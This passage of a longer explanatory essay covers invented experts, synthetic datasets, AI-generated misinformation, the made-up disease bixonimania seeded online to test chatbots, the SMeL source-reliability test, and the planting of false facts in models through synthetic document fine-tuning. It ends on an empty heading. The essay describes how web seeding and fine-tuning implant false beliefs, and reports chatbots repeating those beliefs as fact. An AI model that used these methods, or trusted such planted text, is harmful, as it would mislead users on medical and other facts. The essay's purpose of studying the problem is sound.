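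Pen names are an old convention and often harmless, since novelists who use them don't usually ask readers to rely on who they are. Ortiz's biography, however, said he had spent years outdoors, which gave readers a reason to trust his opinion of camping equipment. Someone invented that history and chose a face for it, so the reviewer was a fabrication even if a person wrote every word of the reviews. The magazine's own editors may still have believed he was real, so the supplier may have deceived them and the publisher may also have been careless.

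An invented reporter can also supply invented sources. In August 2025 the trade publication Press Gazette reported that several outlets had removed articles by a freelance journalist called Margaux Blanchard, who appeared not to exist. One was a *Wired* feature about couples who marry inside video games. *Wired* later acknowledged that it had not properly fact-checked the feature. Another editor, Jacob Furedi, began to uncover the fraud when Blanchard offered him a story about a secretive Colorado town named Gravemont and he could find no evidence of the town.

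Furedi's experience suggests that places are easier to check than people. A town appears in maps, censuses and local news, but a private individual may leave almost no public record. A fabricated article is therefore hardest to expose when it sticks to ordinary people and their feelings, as many magazine features do.

### Why the same names keep appearing

Invented experts in different publications sometimes have the same name. Users of several chatbots have noticed that fictional scientists are often called Sarah Chen and science-fiction heroines are often called Elara Voss. Because models repeat themselves in this way, designers of synthetic data use lists of personas instead of asking a model for a thousand patients.

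Chatbots often repeat the same invented names, partly because of how models choose words. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a program picks one, favouring the likely ones. When the request for "a scientist" is identical, the same names are the most likely each time. If a model gives one full name a probability of 5 per cent, that name will turn up about 50 times in a thousand separate requests. People who invent names also have favourites, but these vary from one novelist to the next, whereas every user of a given chatbot gets names from the same set of likely ones.

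Later training can narrow the range further. Developers adjust models using human ratings of their answers, and Jiayi Zhang and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that raters tend to prefer familiar text. A model trained on such ratings shifts towards its most typical answers. Zhang and colleagues studied diversity in general, so their argument may also explain repeated names, but they did not test this directly.

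A name that language models often choose, such as Sarah Chen, gives an editor reason to call and check that the person exists, but it is weak evidence of invention. Many real scientists are called Sarah Chen, and treating the name as a sign of fakery would insult them. It would also miss invented people whenever a writer had told the model to choose a less common name.

### Patients of unknown origin

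An invented patient is usually one row among thousands, and researchers don't expect to contact the people in a dataset. They rely instead on the dataset's description, which should explain who collected the data, from whom and how. That description is often on a webpage, separate from the data file, so people can download the data without it. Similarly, NVIDIA's export step can remove the columns that hint at Everett's origin.

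According to work from 2026, researchers have trained some clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a disease, on public datasets whose origin nobody has established. One example is a stroke dataset on Kaggle, a popular data-sharing site. It has 5,110 rows with details such as age, blood sugar, smoking and whether the person had a stroke. Its description attributes the data to a "confidential source" and restricts it to educational use, so readers cannot tell which hospital or country the patients came from, or whether the patients were real.

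A file of unknown origin could hold real records, altered real records, generated ones or a mixture. A researcher cannot rule out that the records were invented, and the usual test of a prediction model will not reveal it.

In that test, the researcher splits the dataset in two, trains the model on one part and checks its predictions on the other. Suppose a program invented all the patients, and its designer gave those under 60 a 5 per cent chance of stroke and older ones a 20 per cent chance. The model will recover those two figures from the first part and predict well on the second, because the same program produced both. If the true risks at a hospital are 2 and 8 per cent, the model overstates every patient's risk there by a factor of two and a half, even though its published results look excellent.

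A larger dataset would not help, because more invented rows would only let the model recover the designer's assumptions more exactly. The remedy is to test the model on patient records from a known hospital, where someone can trace them to their source. Such a test can reveal a bad model even if the origin of the training data is unknown. But it cannot make the original dataset evidence about patients, so medical conclusions drawn from that dataset alone would still lack support.

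Invented records can come to be taken as real without anyone lying. A teacher may generate a table of patient records for a class and label it as synthetic, a student may repost it without the label, and a researcher may then take it for hospital data. The researcher is careless if the page gives no source and they don't ask for one. It becomes deliberate deception only if someone knowingly presents the invented patients as real or makes up a hospital as the source. When a dataset has no description of its origin, the reason could be either carelessness or deception.

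The harm from a synthetic dataset can also be harder to notice than the harm from a fake expert. Readers of an article see the expert's name and can look it up, but a doctor who uses a risk calculator sees only a percentage, not the data behind it. Once a paper on the calculator's model is published, later papers can cite it and chatbots can repeat its claims without anyone looking at the data.

### When an invented name belongs to someone

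Even clearly labeled fiction can also be connected with a real person who shares a character's name. The Faker program that generated the name Danielle Everett combines ordinary first names and surnames, so some of the patients it names will share a name with real people. A full name shared by only one American in a million still belongs to about 340 people. Most matches do no harm, since nobody would connect a test record with a stranger in another state. The risk grows as other details also match, such as a profession, town or employer.

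The best-known example dates from 1908, when the *Sunday Chronicle*, an English newspaper, ran a humorous sketch about Artemus Jones, a churchwarden from Peckham who was enjoying himself in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. The writer said he had made the name up. A real Artemus Jones, a barrister who had once written for the same paper, sued for libel, and people who knew him testified that they had taken the sketch to be about him. He was not a churchwarden and did not live in Peckham, but his unusual first name was enough to convince them.

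Readers may mistake a language model's invented character for a real person whether the name is common or unusual. More people share a common name, but an unusual one points more strongly to whoever has it. Models also learn names from text about real people, so a name that seems invented to the user may come with a real person's profession.

Invented companies and web addresses can also be mistaken for real ones, and software can act on them directly. In one security exercise, the fictional target had the same web domain as a real company, and the AI models taking part had access to the open internet.

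Some identifiers have simple safeguards. Synthea uses impossible Social Security numbers, the domain example.com is reserved for use in documents, and American phone numbers from 555-0100 to 555-0199 are set aside for fiction. No personal names are reserved in this way. Designers can search for a name before using it, but while a search will find famous people and large firms, it will miss a private person with no presence online. A company can also register a matching domain after the exercise has been written.

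When an invented person shares a real person's name, it is usually by accident, and the designer's only fault may be not searching for the name first. The match is deliberate when the designer picks a real person's name to borrow their reputation or damage it. Invented identities can also deceive when they match no real person. In an experiment on Reddit, researchers gave AI-run accounts made-up life histories to test how persuasive the accounts were.

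### What 112 examples reveal about harm

Individual cases can't show how common such material is or how often it hurts anyone. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has some figures on both. It suspected the use of AI in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, according to its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025). Its *What’s the harm?* (2026) reports that by October 2026, AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checked. These figures come from one organisation that chooses what to check, so they don't show how much false content is in circulation. Full Fact presented the comparison of the two months as anecdotal.

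*AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, which the charity Full Fact published with the University of Westminster in October 2026, examines 112 items that circulated in Britain between 1 January 2025 and 31 March 2026. They include generated videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements from chatbots, and together they were seen tens of millions of times. The researchers assessed the harm from each item using a model from an earlier four-year project.

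They asked whether an item would give people a substantially false idea or only a slightly inaccurate one, and whether it had substantive potential to cause or contribute to particular harms.

| Finding | Items | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantively false or misleading | 94 | 83.9% |
| Only narrowly inaccurate | 18 | 16.1% |
| Substantive potential for specific harm | 46 | 41.1% |
| No potential for harm, or very little | 66 | 58.9% |

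At least 48 of the 94 misleading items therefore had little or no potential for specific harm, even if all the harmful items were among the 94. Much false content seems to be mostly a nuisance. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025) offer similar evidence in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*. They analysed 91,452 misleading posts on X that users had flagged through Community Notes, and found that the AI-generated posts were more often about entertaining content than the others were.

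Full Fact sorts the possible harms into eight fields:

- serious unrest or vigilante violence
- abuse bad enough to affect someone's health or behaviour
- financial loss through scams and hoaxes
- damage to individual or public health
- people's dealings with the police and the justice system
- attitudes to climate that affect policy
- belief in conspiracy theories that could lead to harm
- wider social and political attitudes

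The list includes very different kinds of harm. A scam takes money from a particular victim on a particular day, and a bank statement can prove the loss. It is harder to say what any one item added to a shift in political attitudes, which may come from hundreds of items over several years. Most of the outcomes the researchers identified were broad, with 39 that could affect a large part of society or all of it, ten that could affect a specific group, eight that could affect individuals in general and one that could affect a specific person. These figures add up to more than 46 because one item can have several outcomes.

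This makes the 41 per cent figure less firm than it looks. It measures potential, and for the broadest outcomes that judgement depends on how heavily the researchers' model weights repeated exposure. Counting only direct harms to identifiable people would probably give a much lower number. Readers most worried about a gradual loss of trust might prefer the 84 per cent, since Full Fact argues that every substantively misleading item gives the public another reason to distrust information.

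The sample is also limited, since Full Fact describes it as a snapshot rather than an exhaustive collection. Even if its 112 items had been chosen at random, the 41 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. They were not, so the true share among all AI-generated falsehoods could lie well outside that range. If the researchers were drawn to the most popular or alarming items, the 41 per cent figure would be too high.

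The study also does little to separate accidents from deception. It covers misinformation and disinformation together, and it uses "disinformation effect" to mean a misleading impression on the audience, whatever the purpose. Both a chatbot's apparently unintended error and a fraudster's video can have this effect, so the figures cannot show how many of the 46 potentially harmful items were created to deceive.

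Accidental leaks are probably under-represented in any such collection, because fact checkers find claims that people share in public, and deceivers want their material to spread. The Philadelphia tip sat in a spam folder for more than two months, the visa forms waited in a government system, and a dataset of doubtful patients may influence a medical model without anyone posting about it. These cases came to light because a company searched its own logs or researchers asked where a file had come from, so the number of known leaks depends heavily on who is looking.

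## How language models take in invented documents and repeat them

In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, worked with her team to invent an eye condition called bixonimania. They published a few texts about it, then asked chatbots about sore eyes to see whether it would come up. In a Scientific American podcast interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she said she had been teaching medical and psychology students how language models work and wanted to show them how a loose mention of a condition online could turn into a disease in a model's answers.

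### An invented eye disease

The team published its first posts about bixonimania on the blogging site Medium in mid-March 2024. Preprints.org, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, received *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*, by Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), on 15 April, approved it on 25 April and put it online the next day. A second paper, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), followed on 6 May. None of these authors exists. Osmanovic Thunström translates the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, as "the Lying Loser". His supposed employer, Asteria Horizon University, is also invented.

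The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*, describes the condition as a pink discoloration of the eyelids that may come from blue light. It reports that a program could recognise bixonimania in photographs with 92% accuracy, and adds that this is impressive "as this entire paper is made up." It also refers to "totally made up individuals" and to the disease's "fictional nature", and labels one of its references fictional. The acknowledgements thank a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise. The disease's name was also a clue. According to La Nación (2026), Osmanovic Thunström chose it because "mania" is a psychiatric term that no doctor would expect to find in the name of an eye condition.

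Anyone who read the whole paper could hardly miss these notices, but none of them is in the abstract. It describes a rare disorder that affects "roughly 1 in 90,000 individuals". The best clue that the paper is invented is a physics error. The abstract gives the range of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which runs from green to red.

Perplexity, an AI search engine, told users that one person in 90,000 might have bixonimania. The preprint's abstract gives the same figure, which suggests that Perplexity's software had found the preprint or a text that repeated it. The software could have taken the figure from the abstract without retrieving any of the notices that the preprint was fictional. Those notices would stay in a copy of the whole document, but retrieval often copies only passages, so it can leave out a notice that isn't near the passage it copies.

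### Answers that came before the papers

Chatbots had started to repeat claims about the disease before either paper was online. On 13 April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes both answers from a report in the journal *Nature*. Preprints.org received the first paper two days later, so neither answer can have come from it. The likely source is the Medium posts, then about four weeks old, or other mentions the team had planted online.

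These answers are very unlikely to have come from training. A developer would have had to crawl the posts, train a model on them, test it and release it, all within four weeks. Retrieval needs only a search engine that has indexed the page, and Copilot was part of Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

Osmanovic Thunström planned the experiment mainly with training in mind. She knew that developers rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, and she invented a university because she expected universities to rank highly as sources. She doubted that a handful of mentions would be enough for the invented word to show up, and was surprised that chatbots had picked up even the blogs. Her doubt makes sense for training, where a few pages are a tiny part of trillions of tokens. In retrieval, few mentions are an advantage, because a search for a word that nobody else has used finds only the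 pages of the people who made it up.

Older medical myths have more documents contradicting them. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimated how many documents in three large training collections support disputed medical claims. In one collection, Dolma, about 46,000 documents supported a link between vaccines and autism, but these were only 31% of the relevant documents. For Gerson therapy as a treatment for cancer, the share was 52%, with about 7,200 supporting documents. Bixonimania had only a few documents, but a search engine could find no rebuttal because no doctor had had a reason to write one.

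The dates also show that a text doesn't need an academic format to get into a chatbot's answers. The preprints may still have made the answers more frequent or more detailed, as Perplexity's figure suggests. To measure that, the team would have needed a second invented disease that appeared only in blog posts.

The chatbots gave some of the answers to questions that named bixonimania, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. The answers about symptoms are more worrying, since patients don't ask about diseases they have never heard of. But Osmanovic Thunström's description of those conversations is fairly reassuring. The chatbots began with conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the usual causes and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses.

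### A citation in a medical journal

In November 2024 *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, published a paper that mentioned the disease. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) described 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in northern India. Its discussion included the sentence "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". POM stands for periorbital melanosis, the medical name for dark circles. The paper added that research on the mechanism was under way.

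The sentence appears in a passage about screen time. Patients in the study with mild dark circles averaged 3.1 hours, those with moderate ones 5.3 and those with severe ones 6.6. That association may well be real, although it doesn't show that screens cause dark circles. The mention of bixonimania made it look as if other researchers had already found a link with light from screens. A false claim like this is harder to correct than a paper that is false throughout, because most of what surrounds it came from actual patients.

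It is unclear how the authors found the preprint. They may have read only the abstract, or a chatbot may have suggested it. Chatbots also invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier audit of open-access biomedical papers flagged thousands of suspected fabrications, and that 18 of the 30 references in one paper on urinary surgery were fabricated. A journal can catch these by checking that each reference exists. The reference to bixonimania would have passed that check, because the preprint was online under the title and authors given. An editor or reviewer had to read the preprint to discover the problem.

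Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it by name. She gave no before-and-after figures, so the size of any effect is unknown. Her explanation is still plausible, because the team's own papers stated that they were made up, while a chatbot that retrieved the *Cureus* article would have found nothing in it to suggest that the disease was fictional.

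### The retraction and the companies' replies

*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the journal acted after *Nature* contacted it. The journal attributed the retraction to "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease." *Nature* published its account of the experiment on 7 April. Three days later, Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint, which had been online for 23 months, because of its "fabricated and non-authentic content." It also took down the first.

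Careful readers learned nothing new from the withdrawal, since the papers already included statements that they were made up. But the server put "Withdrawn" in front of the second paper's title and replaced the abstract with an explanation. Software that retrieves the page now gets the warning in the title and abstract, the parts it is most likely to read.

The chatbots took longer to give a consistent answer. In March 2026 ChatGPT's reply to *Nature* described bixonimania as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later its answers treated the disease as real. Different search results or randomness in how the model generates text could explain the change. La Nación reports that Copilot later described bixonimania as not yet a widely recognised diagnosis, while Perplexity called it an emerging term. Both answers, though cautiously worded, imply that the condition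 exists and that doctors may come to accept it.

OpenAI replied that its technology had become "better at providing safe, accurate medical information." Google said it had always been open about the limits of generative AI and that Gemini advises people to consult professionals on medical questions. This sensible advice still leaves users to find the error. Neither company explained what a chatbot should do when the only sources for a disease are a couple of blog posts.

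Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that before releasing the fiction, the team had talked to physicians, patients and others about how to make the experiment as harmless as possible. They chose a mild disease, and the remedy in the first preprint was two weeks of wearing glasses that filter blue light, so most people who believed in the disease would have come to little harm. But the preprint also claims that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis, and a person with a real infection might therefore have bought glasses and waited.

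### False advice in a doctor's note

Bixonimania is a single case without a comparison group, so it can't show how much a document's appearance matters. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested this more systematically in a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, they ran 3.4 million prompts containing fabricated medical information through 20 language models, including some trained specifically for medicine.

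HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* describes the three kinds of text that contained the false claims: conversations from public forums and social media, real hospital discharge notes, and 300 simulated cases that physicians had checked. The researchers had inserted one false recommendation into each discharge note. They presented each claim once in neutral wording and ten more times with a named logical fallacy, such as circular reasoning or a slippery slope. They recorded whether the model accepted the claim and whether it noticed the fallacy.

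Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the discharge notes fooled the models more often than the social media posts did. Fallacies tended to make the models less vulnerable, which surprised the researchers. A possible explanation is that models have learned from dubious text to treat bad arguments as a warning sign, whereas a doctor's note seldom contains any argument. Such notes list findings and instructions in a flat tone, and Danielle Everett's invented note has the same tone.

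The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of format. A discharge note with one false line is otherwise true, while false claims on forums have often already been debunked. Both differences would make the notes more convincing regardless of format. A better test would put the same false sentence in a note and a forum post. Even so, the result should concern anyone who generates synthetic medical records, because designers try to give those records the same qualities that made these notes persuasive.

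### Fan fiction as a source of facts

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, came closer to that cleaner design. Their Synthetic Media Literacy (SMeL) test measures whether language models ignore untrustworthy sources. They invented 600 government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so that no model could already know about them. A language model then wrote about each one in the style of several sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, *The New York Times*, Reddit and fanfiction.net, a site for amateur stories. Every document came with a web address for its supposed source.

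In one example, an encyclopedia entry gives an invented disability institute a budget of $11 billion. In a fan fiction story about the same institute, a character remembers reading that the budget was $9.5 billion. Someone who needed the figure would take it from the encyclopedia entry, and would keep looking if they found only the story.

Ahdritz and Kleiman set the models three tasks, and in each they told them to disregard untrustworthy sources:

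- **Ignoring a dubious source.** The model gets a factual question and one unreliable document that answers it, among 15 irrelevant ones. It should say that it doesn't know.
- **Resolving a contradiction.** A reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures, and the model should choose the reliable one.
- **Writing a summary.** The model writes a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, each with its own information. It should leave out whatever appears only in the unreliable one.

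The table gives the percentage of failures when the unreliable document was fan fiction and the reliable document, if there was one, was in the style of *Britannica*.

| Model | Fan fiction alone | Contradiction with *Britannica* | Summary from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| o4-mini | 96.7 | 2.3 | 33.5 |
| o3 | 99.8 | 2.8 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

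The models o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They were good at choosing between two conflicting figures, so they could evidently tell an encyclopedia from a story. But when the story was the only source, o3 almost always took its answer from the story. Chatbots were in much the same position with bixonimania in April 2024, when no reliable page contradicted the invented ones.

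The summaries show how a model can identify a text as fiction and still draw on it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning classed fan fiction as creative writing, not a factual source, but allowed examples from the story if another document confirmed them. No other document did, but the draft mentioned that the agency might run grant programmes, and the final version named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed only in the story. Ahdritz and Kleiman report that the model often stopped applying its own warnings in this way as its reasoning went on.

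Language models may repeat invented documents because of how they are trained. They learn from text of all kinds mixed together, mostly without any record of where each document came from, so they have to infer the type of source from its style. A model may learn to recognise a short story without learning that it shouldn't use the story's claims in a factual answer.

Because the documents were synthetic, Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, each with one article from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and added a trivial contradiction to each pair. GPT-4o failed on 28.8% of these pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 24%. Some of Gemini's failures were refusals to choose. When the two articles gave different colours for Colin Powell's shirt, it replied that it didn't know, though it called the Reuters article more trustworthy.

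The test has some weaknesses. Models occasionally treated the facts as possibly invented, and no task involved more than two relevant documents, whereas a real search may return dozens. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, though within the Gemma and Llama families of open models, the larger versions were not significantly better than the smaller ones.

### Training a model on a false fact

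Errors that a model picks up in training outlast the pages they came from. Researchers study these errors by deliberately planting false facts through synthetic document fine-tuning, which means further training a working model on invented documents.

The researchers first write down a false claim. A language model then writes many documents that take the claim for granted, such as news articles, textbook passages and scripts. The researchers train another model to predict these documents word by word, the same way it earlier learned from web pages. This second model absorbs the claim by learning to predict text in which the claim is true, without any instruction to accept it.

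*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for every set of false facts. One set gave bad tips for baking a cake. In another, Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban that they had actually rejected. To measure whether a model had taken in a falsehood, the researchers averaged three scores, including one from a multiple-choice question with a true and a false option and one from an open question, where a second model judged which version the answer supported. When researchers in this field say that a model "believes" something, they mean that its answers agree with the claim on tests like these.

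A claim that a model has learned this way is harder to shift than one it has only read in a prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared the two. For ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning, the researchers trained 25 models, each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. They also trained a model to accept whatever facts appeared in a special block at the start of its input, using 200 to 500 documents per fact. This worked better than stating the fact to a model without this training, but the model abandoned the fact when a user argued with it over several turns. The 25 fine-tuned models resisted such arguments better.

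A user who doubts a chatbot's answer will often say so and ask again. This may correct an error that came from a retrieved page, but the model is more likely to repeat an error it learned in training.

These experiments don't show that a model would learn a claim from a single invented document. The researchers used 40,000 documents of 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, all supporting the same claim, and trained the model on them after its main training was over. Bixonimania appeared in two preprints and a few posts, which would be too little to have an effect in a collection the size of FineWeb. Everett's note alone would presumably have no effect either. Templates are a more realistic danger. If a company generated 40,000 customer emails that all mentioned the same invented refund law, and someone later published them without a label, the file would have much the same structure as the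 researchers' training documents, even though nobody had meant to teach a model about the law.

### Whether a notice prevents uptake

Notices don't work in training as they do for human readers, so labelling such a file may not solve the problem. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested this kind of labelling. In one version, the researchers began every synthetic document with a sentence saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another, they added a longer preamble that summarised the false story and identified the untrue parts.

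Both notices reduced uptake of egregious falsehoods, the ones most at odds with what a model already knows, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. Markers of falsity in synthetic chats gave the same pattern. The models did understand the notices, because when shown the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, they found the disclaimer and recognised that the content was false.

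The way training works may explain this. The notice is a small part of the text that the model learns to predict, and the hundreds of words that follow are easier to predict if the model has stored the false claim. In principle, the model could learn the claim only as something that appears in documents with such a notice. But it predicts those documents just as well if it learns the claim more generally, so training does not discourage this. An egregious falsehood is different because it conflicts with much else the model has learned, and the notice offers a way to resolve the conflict.

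Bixonimania would count as a plausible falsehood here. Its papers contain jokes, but their central claim, that blue light discolours eyelids, contradicts little in a model's other training data. On this evidence, if the team had published 10,000 such papers instead of two, the statements that they were made up would have done little to stop a model trained on all of them from learning to treat the disease as real.

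The notices in *Believe It or Not* stated that the documents were false, whereas a novel shows that it is fiction through its title, style and plot. Models train on many novels without coming to treat Sherlock Holmes as a living person, partly because so much other writing discusses him as a character. Generated fiction about an obscure patient or company has no critics or encyclopedia entries to identify it as fiction. It may therefore be safer to mark such documents so that developers' filters can keep them out of training than to rely on a notice to stop the model from learning them as fact.

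### From false beliefs to conduct

A false fact can also affect what a model does. A model that has absorbed the false tips for baking a cake is likely to put them in a recipe, and an AI agent with a false idea of a company's refund policy might wrongly pay refunds. Another set of facts in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* concerned the meaning of an "ignore below" comment, which could affect a model that reads such comments while it works. But these experiments score models on questions about the facts, so they measure behavior only indirectly.

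Developers already use fiction deliberately to shape how models behave. Meta, for example, invented users so that an assistant could practise carrying out tasks. If invented scenes of an assistant doing its job can teach a model good habits, scenes of an assistant lying or breaking rules could in principle teach bad ones, even if their author wrote them as a test or a warning. The results on disclaimers give some reason to doubt that a notice at the top would prevent this, but those results concern whether a model learns to treat a claim as true, and they may not apply to how it learns to behave.

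### How much of the web is generated

The more of the web that models write, the more often other models will retrieve or train on what they invent. Estimates of how much of the web is generated usually depend on detectors, programs that judge from a text's wording whether a model wrote it. Detectors miss some generated pages and flag some that people wrote.

The share of pages that a detector flags is therefore not the share that models wrote. If *p* is the true generated share, the relation is:

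observed share = *p* × hit rate + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate

The hit rate is the proportion of generated pages that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of human pages that it flags by mistake. Solving for the true share gives:

*p* = (observed share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

If a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 30% of a sample of web pages, the true share is 0.25 ÷ 0.85, or about 29%. This is close to the raw figure because the two errors almost cancel out. If the false-alarm rate is 15% instead, the true share is 0.15 ÷ 0.75, or 20%.

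| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True share if 30% of pages are flagged | Flagged pages that people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 33% | 2% |
| 90% | 5% | 29% | 12% |
| 90% | 15% | 20% | 40% |
| 60% | 5% | 45% | 9% |

The last row describes a detector that misses many generated pages, perhaps because people have edited them or because the models are newer than the detector. The same 30% then implies that models wrote nearly half the sample. An estimate without both error rates could be much too high or much too low.

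Generated text was rare before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so researchers can measure a detector's false-alarm rate by running it on pages from before then. The measured rate is less reliable for recent pages if people have started to write more like chatbots. The hit rate is harder to measure because it requires a sample of generated pages that resembles those online, and nobody has a complete list of the models and prompts people use.

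Estimates of how much text is AI-written depend as much on the definition as on the detector. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* cites an estimate that 89% of open-access biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. That figure includes papers whose authors had a chatbot tidy up their English, so nearly all the findings could still be real. Conversely, a person could write every word of an article but take its only false claim from a chatbot. A detector based on wording would classify that article as human-written, and the invented claim would enter the next model's training data.

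## Who is morally responsible when generated fiction does harm

Suppose a woman with an infected eye puts off seeing a doctor because a chatbot has told her she may have bixonimania. The researchers who invented the disease, the server that hosted their papers and the company that runs the chatbot all contributed to her delay. Philosophers were working on how to divide blame among several parties long before chatbots existed, mostly with governments and large companies in mind.

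### The conditions of responsibility

In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) sets out the usual test for moral responsibility, which is that people are responsible for an outcome insofar as they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

An act normally counts as a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Under this rule, an editor who prints a quotation from an invented expert could deny responsibility by arguing that a rival would have printed it anyway. The rival could make the same argument about the editor, and then nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore loosens the rule to count an act as a cause if, had no one else been ready to do the same, the harm would not have happened without it.

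People acting under compulsion usually still have some choice. Thompson borrows Aristotle's example of a captain in a storm who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain did not choose his options, but he is still responsible for choosing between them. Similarly, a tight deadline may explain why an editor didn't make ten phone calls, but not why she made none.

Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Thompson doesn't require people to foresee the exact mistake that led to the harm. An oil executive may not have known that a drilling crew would skip a particular procedure, but if he rewarded the crew for speed, he should have known that such mistakes were likely. This matters for generated fiction because hardly anyone can predict which invented story will spread outside its original context or who will believe it, but the general pattern is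 now well known.

The test is about blame for past harm. People can also have a duty to prevent or repair harm even when they aren't to blame for it. For example, someone who innocently shares a false story should delete it on learning the truth. Kiener (2024) discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks the driver is still answerable for the death in a way that a bystander is not.

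### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, gave the difficulty of dividing blame in large organisations its usual name, the problem of many hands. The reasoning behind it runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only insofar as they caused it, knew enough and had a choice.
2. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions, each in a different way.
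3. Often none of them caused, understood or controlled the whole result.
4. So it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for it.

Thompson rejects two common answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members alike, either making the careful as guilty as the careless or excusing everyone. He prefers to describe the outcome more precisely. For example, it may be impossible to name a person who caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but possible to name the one who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well.

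Braham and van Hees distinguish responsibility voids from fragmented responsibility. In a void, several people's actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, they are responsible for different features of the outcome. The two can look alike to the victim, who in both cases finds nobody to blame for the whole, but in the fragmented case some people still owe an apology or a correction.

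Thompson concedes that individuals' shares of blame may not add up to the harm, since a few small lapses can combine into a disaster. He proposes giving named people the job of watching for faults in an organisation's structure, with enough independence and knowledge to do it. If they fail, everyone knows whom to hold responsible. This is hard to apply to generated fiction, which may pass from a classroom to a website to a technology company, because no one has authority over all three to appoint an overseer.

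### The responsibility gap

The problem of many hands arises even if every contributor is human. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that machines which learn create a further problem. It starts from the ordinary rule that a machine's user is responsible for the results as long as the machine works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is at fault, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

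Matthias held that this rule depends on control, and that nobody can justly be responsible for what they could not control. He then gave five premises:

1. Programmers increasingly create systems whose exact workings they do not know and cannot check for errors.
2. A system's surroundings shape its behaviour, as well as its original program.
3. Useful systems have to learn while they operate, so they will make mistakes.
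4. Human supervision is often impossible or too expensive, because the machine knows more than its operator or works too fast.
5. Society cannot do without such systems.

He concluded that no one has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no specialist. Checking every diagnosis would require the specialist whom the program replaces.

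The premise about programmers is true of generated fiction. No one at NVIDIA chose Danielle Everett's blood pressure, and no one could have predicted it by inspecting the model. The premise about surroundings is also largely true, because a model's output depends on the prompt and any pages the software retrieves.

The other three premises are weaker. A language model's weights do not change while it answers, so a chatbot's mistakes are not a necessary part of learning on the job. Supervision is usually easy when the output is one short story, because a person can read it in a few minutes and decide what to do with it. It is impractical for a chatbot with millions of users or a file of several hundred thousand personas, although even then the designer can check a sample and label the whole file. The necessity premise is weaker because few people need an unlabelled news story about invented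 events, whereas a village without a pathologist may need a diagnostic program.

Under Matthias's rule about tools, someone who asks a model for a convincing false news story is responsible for how they use it, because the model has worked as specified. The rule is less clear about hallucinations, because a false answer to a factual question resembles the exploding candle, except that the developers warn users it may happen.

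### Replies to Matthias

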